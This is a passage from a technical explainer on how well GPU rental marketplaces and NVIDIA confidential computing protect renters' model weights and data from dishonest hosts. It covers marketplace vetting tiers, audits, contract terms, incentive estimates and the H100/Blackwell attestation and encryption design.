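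A customer can also learn about another customer's work when they use separate GPUs in the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards. One customer's program repeatedly timed its own reads from system memory, which slowed down when a neighbour's GPU was writing there. From these timings it could estimate how long the neighbour's answers were and, for some models, whether the model had refused a request. The leak comes from the shared memory controller, not from a fault in NVIDIA's driver. The attack requires the neighbour's model to keep writing to system memory as it runs, and the complete attack failed on about a third of new runs. A typical production server showed no measurable leak, and a model that fits entirely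 in VRAM, like the one in the running example, probably leaks little.

### What a gaming card lacks

Protecting weights from the host requires four things: a processor that encrypts the VM's memory, encrypted transfers between processor and GPU, a firewall that closes the PCIe windows into VRAM, and GPU attestation, which lets the renter check that a genuine GPU is in the protected mode. NVIDIA's supported method requires a confidential VM on a server processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues stress that the GPU's protection cannot work without a confidential VM, so an H100 in a server that cannot run one is as exposed as any other card.

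The reverse combination, an RTX 4090 in a server that supports confidential VMs, would not protect the weights either. The processor would encrypt the VM's memory, so the host could not read the weights there. But the GPU could not read that memory either, so the driver would have to pass the weights through a shared buffer outside it. They would have to be unencrypted in that buffer, because the GPU needs to compute with them and the RTX 4090 has no supported way to receive encrypted weights and decrypt them on the card. The host could therefore read them in the buffer, on the PCIe link and in VRAM.

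NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware that the company has validated for its confidential containers, which run inside confidential VMs. The table adds two products that are not on NVIDIA's list but that renters might expect to find there.

| GPU | Confidential computing | Supported arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | One GPU, or several in a special "protected PCIe" mode |
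| B200 | Yes | One or several GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | One GPU |
| GeForce cards, including the RTX 4090 | Not listed | None |
| DGX Spark (GB10 chip) | No | None |

The listed processors are AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, all server chips. An ordinary gaming PC therefore has neither a listed processor nor a listed GPU. The list covers one NVIDIA product, and other systems may support more hardware. For example, Jain and colleagues also name the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of connected GPUs.

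A chip's generation doesn't reliably indicate whether it offers this protection. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing as a feature of its Blackwell generation. But according to an answer in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, doesn't support it, and this limit is specific to the GB10, the machine's chip.

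Some GeForce chips may lack the circuits needed for confidential computing, while others may have them switched off. The GeForce RTX 5090 uses the same chip design, GB202, as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which supports confidential computing. This suggests that the RTX 5090 has at least some of the circuits and that NVIDIA has not enabled them. The RTX 4090 may well lack them, because it belongs to the older Ada generation and NVIDIA's list includes no Ada cards, not even the L40S made for servers. Even if an owner switched the circuits on, attestation would still be a problem, because a renter's check relies on a secret key inside the GPU and a certificate from NVIDIA for that key.

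## What do marketplace labels and contracts guarantee?

Nothing in an ordinary rented machine stops its owner from reading the renter's model weights and data, so the renter relies on the owner choosing not to. Marketplaces try to make that choice more likely by labeling some hosts as more trustworthy than others and by writing contracts that hosts and renters must accept.

### "Verified" on Vast.ai

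Vast.ai has three levels of host: unverified, verified and data center. Every new machine starts out unverified, and software decides whether it moves up. In *Understanding Verification*, Vast.ai describes this process as fully automated and lists four things that the software weighs:

- *Reliability*: Vast.ai typically favours machines that are online at least 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.
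- *Configuration*: newer and more expensive GPUs do better, as do machines with more of them. A server with eight RTX 5090s ranks far ahead of a computer with one. Fast networks and support for virtual machines also help.
- *Benchmark score*: a figure called DLPerf estimates how fast the machine would run typical deep-learning work.
- *Supply and demand*: the software prefers the kinds of machine that renters currently want.

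None of these concerns what the host does with a renter's data. A test for that would be hard to add, because a host who copied the 16 GB model in the running example to a second disk would have the same uptime and benchmark score afterwards.

Under the fourth criterion, the marketplace uses the label to manage supply as well as quality. A dishonest owner of eight popular cards could therefore be verified much sooner than an honest owner of a single card in low demand.

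Some of the minimum requirements concern security. Hosts must turn off password logins for remote access, keep the kernel patched and use the machine only for hosting. These rules make it harder for an outsider to break in and take the renter's files, but they don't restrict the host's own administrator account.

Vast.ai can withdraw the "verified" label if it detects abuse, but a host who quietly copies a renter's weights or data gives it nothing to detect. The company doesn't really present "verified" as a security label. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, it recommends verified hosts for general computing and data centers for customers with the highest security requirements. But a new renter could easily take "verified" to mean that someone has checked who the owner is.

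### Data-center status

Vast.ai checks hosts that apply for data-center status. The host must be a registered business with at least five GPU servers in a professionally managed facility. Its owners must pass an identity check, and the business must sign a separate hosting agreement, according to *Become a Certified Data Center*. Vast.ai asks for government identity documents, recent company records, and a contract or invoice that links the business to the building. It also compiles information on who owns the business and where its money comes from.

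In return, the host gets a blue label, a higher place in search results and inclusion in the Secure Cloud filter. Renters who want the extra assurance can tick a box to hide all other offers.

Vast.ai therefore knows who these hosts are, but renters see only an identification number and a country, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in their SemiAnalysis review, *Vast.ai*. Renters cannot look up a company's certificate if they don't know which company it is.

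Vast.ai's own pages also disagree about whether a data center needs a certificate at all:

| Where Vast.ai says it | Date | Is ISO 27001 required? |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* | Undated; written before Vast.ai's first SOC 2 audit in 2025, and still online in April 2026 | Yes, as a minimum |
| *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* | 2025 | Yes, as a minimum |
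| Instructions for data-center hosts | Undated | Yes, with an active certificate |
| *Become a Certified Data Center* | Undated; online in June 2026 | No, certificates are "not strictly required" |

Vast.ai may have relaxed the rule and left the older pages unchanged, or the application page may be an advertisement to hosts that is looser than the actual procedure. The pages' dates don't show which explanation is right. Elsewhere, Vast.ai describes its Secure Cloud sites as meeting ISO 27001 "and/or" a Tier 3 or 4 standard, so a site without the ISO certificate would also qualify.

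Data-center tiers and ISO 27001 certification are poor substitutes for each other. Tiers grade how well a building keeps running when power or cooling fails, so a highly rated building can still have a dishonest tenant. A renter who needs ISO 27001 should therefore ask for the certificate. Vast.ai offers to supply data centers' certificates to customers whose compliance teams require them.

It also matters which company the certificate names. Many owners of GPU servers rent space in someone else's building, and Vast.ai's request for an invoice from the data center suggests that it expects this. The building's operator may hold the certificate while the host, a different company, has the administrator accounts on the servers. In that case, the auditors may have closely examined the locks and cameras but not the people who can read the renter's files.

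### What the auditors examine

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that wants a certificate lists the risks to its information and chooses measures, known as controls, to address them. It records the controls it applies in a Statement of Applicability. An outside body then audits the whole system, and the certificate normally lasts three years.

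A certificate can cover a whole company or a small part of it. Runpod is unusually clear about the scope of its certificate. The certificate runs from August 2026 to August 2029 and covers the management system that supports Runpod's services, and the company says it does not cover individual products or services.

Under SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an auditor reports on a company's controls. Vast.ai explains in *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2025) that a Type I report assesses the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report assesses how they worked over a period of months. Vast.ai's first Type II audit covered three months, and the company then moved to a 12-month cycle.

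Both audits help against ordinary carelessness. An auditor might check that a company removes the accounts of people who leave, encrypts its backups and limits administrator rights to staff who need them. But the auditor will accept that some employees have those rights, because somebody has to administer the servers. Good controls can make a dishonest administrator easier to catch, but they don't make the files unreadable to that person.

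A marketplace's own SOC 2 report is also limited to the marketplace's systems. Vast.ai's Type II announcement and the earlier *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type I Certification* both describe the audit as one of its "platform infrastructure". In the ordinary sense of that term, this would include the website, the customer accounts and the servers that pass on a renter's environment variables, but not a host's own machine, such as a gaming PC in Czechia.

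Vast.ai says that its Secure Cloud "benefits from" the audit. This is fair in that a renter there also depends on Vast.ai's platform, but it does not mean that the auditor visited the data centers. SOC 2 rules let a company leave its subcontractors' controls out of the report, as long as the report discloses the omission. A renter can get the full report from Vast.ai and read the system description, which should show which machines the auditor considered.

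### Runpod's two clouds

Runpod also has a cheaper tier and a vetted one. The cheaper tier, Community Cloud, runs on machines from individual providers. Runpod says that all these providers must pass an identity check and that larger ones must also sign a provider agreement and a service-level agreement. Community Cloud is closed to new hosts, so it will presumably shrink as the current hosts' hardware ages.

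The identity check gives Community Cloud an advantage over Vast.ai's verified tier, whose criteria don't include one. A host has more reason to behave if he knows the marketplace has a copy of his passport. But this check, too, happens before the rental, so it provides no information about what the host does during the rental.

Secure Cloud is meant for much larger operators. Runpod's *Partner requirements* sets a minimum of 100 kW of GPU servers, which is roughly ten servers with eight H100s each, at around 10 kW per server. Partners need a SOC 2 Type I report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or compliance with PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. They also need security and technical staff on site around the clock. They must keep the servers in a separate locked rack or cage and log everyone who goes in. Runpod reviews those logs, along with security audit results and plans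 for handling incidents.

These physical protections are better than most renters could arrange themselves. They keep out thieves, other tenants of the building and curious visitors. But the partner is the host, and the people allowed into the cage are its own staff and approved data-center personnel.

Runpod's documents are inconsistent in much the same way as Vast.ai's. In its *Data Processing Agreement*, Runpod describes its Secure Cloud data centers as certified under both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. But it requires partners to have only one credential, which can be a SOC 2 Type I report, an audit of controls as they stood on a single day. On its compliance page, Runpod advises customers to confirm specific requirements because coverage varies by provider and region.

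Runpod advertises that it encrypts all stored data by default. According to the same agreement, Amazon and the Secure Cloud data centers provide that encryption. If the data center also manages the keys, the host can decrypt the renter's disk.

Runpod says in *Keeping Data Secure* that each customer gets a container on a machine, typically with four to eight GPUs, that other customers may be using at the same time. It also says that none of its protections give customers physical custody of the machine, and that renting won't satisfy a policy that requires it.

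The table compares these tiers with two other marketplaces. TensorDock rents out virtual machines on a worldwide network of hosts. Targon, whose hosts are anonymous by design, relies on confidential VMs instead of vetting hosts. The last column describes standard rentals.

| Offer | Who the host is | Where the machine stands | What someone has checked | What technically stops the host from reading |
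|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, verified | Anyone whose machine qualifies | Wherever the host keeps it | Uptime, speed and configuration | Nothing |
| Vast.ai, Secure Cloud | A registered business, usually with five or more servers | A data center | Identity, ownership and perhaps ISO 27001 | Nothing |
| Runpod, Community Cloud | An existing individual or small provider | Wherever the host keeps it | Identity | Nothing |
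| Runpod, Secure Cloud | A partner with at least 100 kW of GPU servers | A locked rack or cage in a data center | The business, at least one security credential and access logs | Nothing |
| TensorDock | A member of its host network | The host's site | The host has signed a supplier agreement | Nothing, if the VM is an ordinary one |
| Targon | Anonymous | Wherever the host keeps it | The hardware and software, through attestation | A confidential VM using Intel TDX |

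### What the contracts promise

A contract can forbid a host to access customer data even if nothing on the machine prevents it. Under TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement*, the supplier "shall not access Customer Data" and must not disclose it. Suppliers also accept liability for losses that TensorDock or the customer suffers if they breach their duty of confidentiality.

With such a ban in place, a host can't claim that nobody prohibited copying. The ban also gives the marketplace clear grounds to expel a host and gives a hosting company a rule to put in its staff handbook. But the agreement is between TensorDock and the host, so a renter who wanted to enforce it directly would first have to persuade a court that a third party can rely on it. That depends on the governing law and the rest of the wording.

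Vast.ai has its data-center hosts sign an expanded hosting agreement and a separate data processing agreement, a contract about handling personal data. The renter has a different *Data Processing Agreement* with Vast.ai, which doesn't fit the running example well. Under European data-protection law, a controller is a company that decides why personal data is processed, a processor is a company that processes it on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a subcontractor that helps the processor. In the renter's agreement, the renter is the controller and Vast.ai is the processor.

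The annex describes the personal data as contact details and online trackers, and the people concerned as Vast.ai's customers. It doesn't include patients whose records are in a training set. The approved sub-processors are Stripe, Google, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft. The list includes no hosts, although the patients' records would be on a host's machine.

The agreement could reasonably be read as covering hosts, because it defines a sub-processor broadly and requires Vast.ai to bind every sub-processor to equivalent terms. A hospital would probably still want this settled in writing before uploading anything.

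Runpod's agreement is a better fit because it covers personal data inside the customer's own files and lists the customer's clients among the people whose data may be involved. It takes effect only after the customer fills it in, signs it and sends it to Runpod, so opening an account and renting a GPU isn't enough. Its security annex describes Amazon's platform and the Secure Cloud data centers, but not Community Cloud hosts. Runpod may keep the names of some sub-processors confidential until the customer signs a non-disclosure agreement.

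Agreements of this type apply only to personal data, which usually doesn't include model weights or unreleased code. A company whose only secret is its model needs a general confidentiality clause instead.

#### Who pays if a host steals

Runpod's terms of service disclaim responsibility for what Community Cloud hosts do. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, quotes the clause in *Runpod No Responsibility for Community Cloud Hosts*. It also quotes a passage that calls Runpod "only the venue" that connects hosts with customers and says Runpod is not a party to their dealings.

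In the wording ConductAtlas quotes, the terms cap Runpod's own liability "for any cause whatsoever" at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is less. A renter who paid $2,000 in that period and lost a model that cost $50,000 to build could recover at most $100 from Runpod.

These terms are dated 24 March 2026, and ConductAtlas captured them again in October. According to its machine-written summary, customers are responsible for securing and encrypting their own data, and disputes go to individual arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days. The limit also applies to the data processing agreement, which is subject to whatever cap is in the customer's main contract. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap.

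Other marketplaces also limit their liability. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) sets the cap at the *greater* of $100 and the amount the customer prepaid for the offer in question, so the cap rises with prepayments above $100. It applies to claims under the platform's terms, while a separate agreement governs the computing service. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* exclude damages of any kind. Courts don't always enforce such clauses in full, and TensorDock's terms state that some places restrict them.

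Even if a marketplace caps its own liability, the renter can still sue a host who steals the files, for instance for trade-secret theft, but has to identify the host first. Runpod's identity checks would help, because a court could order the company to disclose the host's name. The renter would then have to prove that the copy came from that host's machine. In the United States, the renter would also have to show reasonable measures to keep the information secret, because trade-secret law protects it only on that condition. The host's lawyer would question whether putting an unencrypted file on a stranger's computer met that requirement.

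Contracts are therefore more useful for choosing a marketplace than for recovering a loss. A marketplace that accepted a large liability for its hosts' conduct would have to vet and watch them more carefully than one that owes $100 and has much less at stake apart from its reputation.

### Does a host have a reason to look?

Vast.ai's argument that hosts have little incentive to look can be put as a simple inequality. Let V be what a copy is worth to the host, p the chance that someone catches him, and L what he loses if that happens. For a host who cares only about money, copying pays when

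V > pL.

This assumes the host keeps the benefit even if caught. If he has to give it back, the condition becomes (1 − p)V > pL, which is nearly the same when p is small.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man rents out one RTX 4090 on Vast.ai and makes a profit of $100 a month. If Vast.ai expelled him, he would lose a year's profit before finding another use for the card, so L = $1,200. He thinks the chance of being caught is 1%, so pL = $12, and any file worth more than $12 to him is worth copying. If he could sell the renter's fine-tuned model for $300, the chance of being caught would have to be above 300/1,200, or 25%, to deter him.

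Suppose a data-center company would lose $2 million in contracts if customers learned that it had copied their files, and the chance of detection is 2% because several people would have to know and one of them might talk. The expected loss, pL, is then $40,000, so no sensible manager would copy a $300 model.

The comparison supports Vast.ai to some extent. Data-center status selects for hosts with more to lose, and identity checks raise L for every host, because an expelled host can't simply return under another name and may have to deal with the police. Even "verified" probably has a similar but weak effect, since it favours people who have invested in expensive servers.

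Vast.ai's first two reasons, trusted status and reputation, both increase L, the amount a host loses if caught. But the host's expected loss is L multiplied by p, the chance of detection, which is probably close to zero when a host copies files from a container. If p is one in 10,000, even the company with $2 million at stake has an expected loss of only $200.

Any copying would also be done by individual employees, whose incentives differ from the company's. A system administrator at the data center might lose a job worth $80,000 a year. With the same 2% chance of detection, the administrator's expected loss, pL, is $1,600. Stealing a model that would sell for $5,000 is then worthwhile for the administrator, even though the employer would strongly object. Logged access and separation of duties, controls of the kind ISO 27001 and SOC 2 auditors look for, help by raising p, the chance of detection,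 for a single dishonest employee.

Vast.ai's third reason is that finding and exploiting valuable data takes effort. To include this, let f be the share of rentals that contain something worth taking and c the cost of searching one rental. If the host risks detection only when he takes something, searching pays when

f(V − pL) > c.

Suppose one rental in 200 on the RTX 4090 holds a model worth $300. The expected gain from searching is then (300 − 12)/200, or $1.44 per rental. That is too little to justify spending half an hour looking through a stranger's files, so Vast.ai is right about hosts who search by hand.

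A script would change the answer, because c would be close to zero once somebody had written it. The script could list every file above a certain size, compare the files with the published checksums of public models and flag the rest. Hosts could share it, and the $1.44 would add up for a host with hundreds of rentals a year. The effort of selling a stolen model is a better obstacle, because a buyer has to believe that the model is useful, and a niche model may have no buyers whom the host could find without giving himself away.

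The argument fails in two cases for reasons that have little to do with p. One is a host whose aim is to steal data rather than earn rental income. Losing future rentals would hardly deter him, and because hosts set their own prices, he could list good GPUs cheaply to attract renters. A renter who always takes the cheapest offer would be more likely than average to rent from such a host.

The other is that V is only what the copy is worth *to the host*, which can be small even when the renter's loss is large. A hospital's patient records might be worth very little to a man with a gaming PC, but if he posted them online as a joke, the hospital would face regulators, lawsuits and angry patients. Some people also look at private files out of curiosity, which an estimate of resale value doesn't account for.

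So the incentive argument is strongest for a renter who runs an ordinary model on a large, identifiable host. It is weakest when the host is anonymous or when a particular person would make a special effort to obtain the model or data.

### What a clean record shows

Vast.ai claims six years without a major incident, but this is evidence that renters' weights and data are safe only to the extent that a theft would be detected.

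As another invented example, suppose that hosts have secretly copied 100 renters' models, and that each theft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming known. The chance that none of them has become known is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If there had been no thefts, the chance of a clean record would be 100%. These chances are so close that a clean record should barely change anyone's mind about whether the thefts happened. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of the 100 thefts at about 48%.

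If each theft had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming known, the same record would be very strong evidence, because the chance that all 100 stayed hidden would be less than 1 in 30,000. The record is therefore informative about outages, deleted files and hosts who use stolen passwords, because customers notice those and complain.

Hosts who copy weights seldom draw a complaint. The theft might become public if the host published the model, sold it to someone who told others, or ran a service whose answers the renter recognised. A host who only used the model privately could probably keep the theft secret forever.

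Even a renter who found his weights on the internet would struggle to tell who took them. He has probably also kept copies on his laptop and in cloud storage, and perhaps on several machines rented from different hosts. Unless each copy carried a different hidden mark, any of them could be the source. Lists of known incidents will therefore tend to undercount thefts by hosts, and some may be listed as leaks of unknown origin.

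Promises to notify customers have the same gap. In their data processing agreements, Vast.ai and Runpod both promise to report a personal data breach without undue delay once they become aware of it, so neither breaks that promise if it never learns of the copying.

Renters can collect slightly better evidence by leaving bait, such as a fake cloud key in an environment variable or in a file with a tempting name. The renter gets an alert if anyone tries the key. No legitimate program would use it, so an alert would be strong evidence that somebody had read the files, and putting a different key on each machine would show which machine it came from. A marketplace could do this on a large scale by renting from its own hosts under ordinary-looking accounts. That would raise p for every host who steals credentials, but it wouldn't catch a host who copies the weights and never tries the keys.

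## How does an H100-class GPU keep its owner out?

Even with audits and contracts, a host can read a renter's weights. Confidential computing prevents this if the machine's server processor and GPU both support it. NVIDIA first offered the full feature on the H100, a Hopper-generation data-center GPU, and has since extended it to some Blackwell cards.

### The confidential VM

The renter's software runs in a confidential VM using Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues explain that the processor creates a new key for each confidential VM. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts what the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The host's hypervisor still starts the VM, gives it memory and decides when it runs. But it has no access to the key, so the tools that copy an ordinary VM's memory to a file would give the host nothing readable.

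Encrypting memory isn't quite enough to keep the owner out. AMD's original VM memory encryption, SEV, hid the contents of memory but let the hypervisor rearrange it, and Morbitzer's attack did so to make a program inside the VM send out decrypted data. SEV-SNP blocks this kind of rearrangement. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV because it protects the integrity of memory.

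Disks and network cards can't read the VM's private memory either. The VM encrypts data before handing it to them, which works well because they only store or forward it. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs its own way to decrypt the data and keep the result from the host.

Under NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the GPU driver runs only inside the confidential VM, and the host has no NVIDIA driver. The host therefore can't alter the driver or use NVIDIA's command for copying a program's VRAM.

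### Signed firmware

The host turns on the GPU's confidential computing mode by changing a setting stored on the card, and the change takes effect at the next reset. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, so the renter needs a way to check remotely that it is on.

A GPU contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware, and anyone who could replace that firmware could probably make the card reveal its memory. The GPU therefore starts in stages and runs each piece of firmware only after verifying its digital signature. Gu and colleagues give the order:

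1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its built-in code checks its firmware, and on some systems a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The FSP then starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the card.
3. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that handles much of the work specific to confidential computing.

The driver inside the VM supplies the GSP's firmware. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the driver has to put the firmware in shared memory, where the host can alter it. The FSP copies the firmware and verifies the signature on its own copy. If the host alters the shared version before the FSP copies it, the check fails, and any later change has no effect.

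NVIDIA publishes little about these processors. Gu and colleagues worked out their roles from patents, talks and the open parts of the driver, and found that NVIDIA attributes attestation to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the protected part of the chip. But outsiders can't inspect the processors' firmware, so a renter has to trust NVIDIA to have written it properly.

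### Key agreement

The driver and the GSP next use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to establish a shared secret. In its simplest form, both sides start with a large prime p and a number g. The driver generates a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GSP generates a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, mod p, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p. The host can watch everything that passes between them, but can't feasibly calculate the shared number from it.

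The driver and GPU derive all their other keys from this shared secret. On an H100, Gu and colleagues list 6 keys for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines used for secure transfers has four keys, because each direction of travel has separate keys for requests from the operating system and from ordinary programs.

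A Diffie–Hellman exchange doesn't prove who is at the other end. A host could put a program between the driver and the GPU, agree on a separate secret with each, and read everything that passes between them. So the renter also needs attestation, which provides evidence that the driver has reached a genuine GPU.

### The firewall

In confidential computing mode, a firewall blocks PCIe access to most of the H100's control registers and to a large area of its memory called the compute protected region.

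In the register scan by Gu and colleagues, the firewall cut the share of fields with non-zero values from 7.94% to 0.02%. With the firewall on, 99.78% of fields returned zero, so an attacker can't easily tell a hidden register from an unused address.

That 0.02% still amounts to 1,042 fields. The host needs some registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of them do. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why these remain visible. The number of fields doesn't measure the risk, since one register that should have been hidden could matter more than a thousand harmless ones.

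The GPU also restricts what its own circuits can do. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside that region causes a fault. Copy engines can take data out, but they encrypt it first. So a bug in the renter's GPU program shouldn't be able to write readable weights to memory the host can see. NVIDIA's cards already protected films in a similar way, by keeping decoded frames in an area from which only the display hardware could send them out.

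An owner could also try to reach the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on server motherboards that lets technicians repair a machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential computing mode gives this controller only general information about the card's health. The mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, because someone could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can choose a "devtools" mode, which encrypts transfers as usual but fails attestation.

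### The bounce buffer

Since the GPU can't read the VM's private memory, the two exchange data through an area of shared memory called a bounce buffer. To load weights, the VM encrypts them with one of the agreed keys and puts the result in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, decrypts it and writes the weights into the protected region. Answers travel back the same way. The host can read the buffer and record traffic on the PCIe link, but he gets only encrypted data from either.

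The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It uses the key and a 96-bit number, the initialization vector (IV), to produce a stream of random-looking bits S. The sender combines this with the data P bit by bit, which gives the encrypted message C = P ⊕ S. This is secure only if the sender never uses the same stream twice. If two messages shared a stream, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

A host who knew P₁, perhaps because it was an unchanged part of the public base model, could then calculate P₂. The driver and GPU prevent this by increasing the IV after every message. The receiver keeps its own count, so decryption fails if the host sends an old message again. AES-GCM also attaches a tag to each message, which lets the receiver detect any change the host makes in transit.

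The supply of IVs is limited, so a long-running VM eventually needs new keys. NVIDIA's software can replace them automatically, but release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell cards and in one multi-GPU mode on Hopper. In that Hopper mode, the renter has to shut down the VM and start a new one to get new keys.

Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, they found that the driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of the queue's information readable. The host can follow the status of commands, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the queue's pointers. On another route, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so the host might be able to estimate sizes from timing. These leaks concern activity, and none exposed weights.

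However, Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the security of the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because the software at the VM's end is closed-source. A model server would normally load its weights by this route, so the renter depends mainly on NVIDIA's account of the copy engines. In their slides, Gu and colleagues still conclude that the design secures bulk data, though not always the context around it.

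Newer hardware can do without the bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs support two standards, TDISP and IDE, that let a GPU access the VM's memory directly and encrypt the PCIe link in hardware. The processor, firmware and driver must support them too, and any PCIe switch in between must pass the encrypted traffic through.

### How the GPU proves what it is

All this protects the renter only if the machine really contains a suitable GPU in the right mode. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU, which neither the card's ordinary software nor the host can read. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for this key.

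When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key, which it certifies with the device key.

A program called a verifier then makes several checks, which Gu and colleagues traced in NVIDIA's tools:

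1. *Certificates*: It follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key through the device, the batch of keys and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver might supply a false one.
2. *Revocation*: It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates, for example because a key leaked.
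3. *Signature*: It checks that the attestation key really signed the report.
4. *Reference values*: It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements for the driver and the card's firmware, and compares them with the report's 64 measurement records. Any mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

A passing report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware with the right settings. It doesn't identify the card's owner or location, which is one reason forged and borrowed reports have to be considered separately. The revocation check helps only after NVIDIA has learned of a problem.

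NVIDIA can run the verifier as an online service, but its *Deployment Guide* also describes a local version and one that customers host themselves. If the host supplied the VM's software, he could include a local verifier that accepts everything, so the renter must also check the processor's report, which contains a measurement of the VM as it started. Intel or AMD vouches for the processor much as NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. Even a customer who hosts the verifier relies on NVIDIA for the keys and reference values. With confidential computing, the renter therefore has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD instead of an unknown host.

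The renter also has to make sure the check happens. In the full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can mark it after a successful check, but a user can also do so by hand. A badly written start-up script could therefore skip attestation, and the model would still run normally.

### The 8-billion-parameter model on an H100

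Suppose the renter now takes the fine-tuned model to a host with an H100. The 16 GB of weights fit in the card's 80 GB of memory. The procedure below follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, simplified for one renter and one VM.

1. At home, the renter creates a key K and encrypts the weights with it. He uploads the encrypted file to the host and keeps K on a key server outside the host's control. He also builds the VM's software and records the measurement it should produce.
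2. The host starts the confidential VM with the H100 attached, and the driver and GPU agree on their keys. The machine doesn't yet hold anything that would let the host read the weights.
3. The VM requests K. The key server sends back a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The VM collects a report from the processor and another from the GPU, both tied to the nonce. It also creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and has the processor include a hash of the public key in its report.
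5. The key server checks both reports. It refuses to release K if the nonce is old, the VM's software has changed, a security feature is off, or the GPU has unapproved firmware or a revoked certificate.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts K with the VM's public key and sends it. The host's network carries the message, but only the VM has the private key to open it.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory and sends them through the bounce buffer to the GPU. The model can then start answering prompts.

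The key server uses the two reports to tell the renter's program from one that the host controls. A renter who uploads K before checking the reports may expose the weights to the host.

The weights are under a different form of protection at each stage:

| Where the weights are | What protects them | What the host can read |
|---|---|---|
| Host's disk | The renter's key K | Encrypted data |
| VM's private memory | The processor's key for this VM | Nothing readable |
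| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | A key shared by the driver and GPU | Encrypted data |
| H100's memory | The firewall | Nothing |

The processor's measurement has to cover the disk's contents, at least indirectly, as well as the kernel and start-up settings. Otherwise, a host could leave the kernel and settings unchanged and replace the model server with one that sends him the weights. Builders of confidential VMs usually prevent this by putting a hash of the disk in the measured start-up settings, so that the kernel rejects altered files.

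NVIDIA has validated a commercial version of this arrangement with Fortanix, a company that sells attestation and key-management services. Each test machine was a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition cards. Fortanix releases the model's key only after checking the evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The VM has remote login switched off, and its outgoing connections go only to Fortanix and other approved addresses.

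When the VM shuts down, the processor and GPU destroy their temporary keys, and the GPU wipes its protected memory before the host can see that memory again. The host can keep the encrypted file but can't decrypt it without K. The renter should also tell the key server to stop releasing K when the rental ends. Otherwise the host could later start the same VM again, pass the same checks and have a working copy of the model. He still couldn't read the weights, but he might be able to send the model prompts.

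### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which usually exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The generations differ most in how they protect this link.

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected system | NVLink | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | One | Not in use | Unencrypted, behind a firewall |
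| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | Eight | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 | One, or up to eight | Encrypted | NVIDIA documents no encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | One | None on the card | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 | Encrypted | NVIDIA documents no encryption |

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, and assigns all of them to one confidential VM. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

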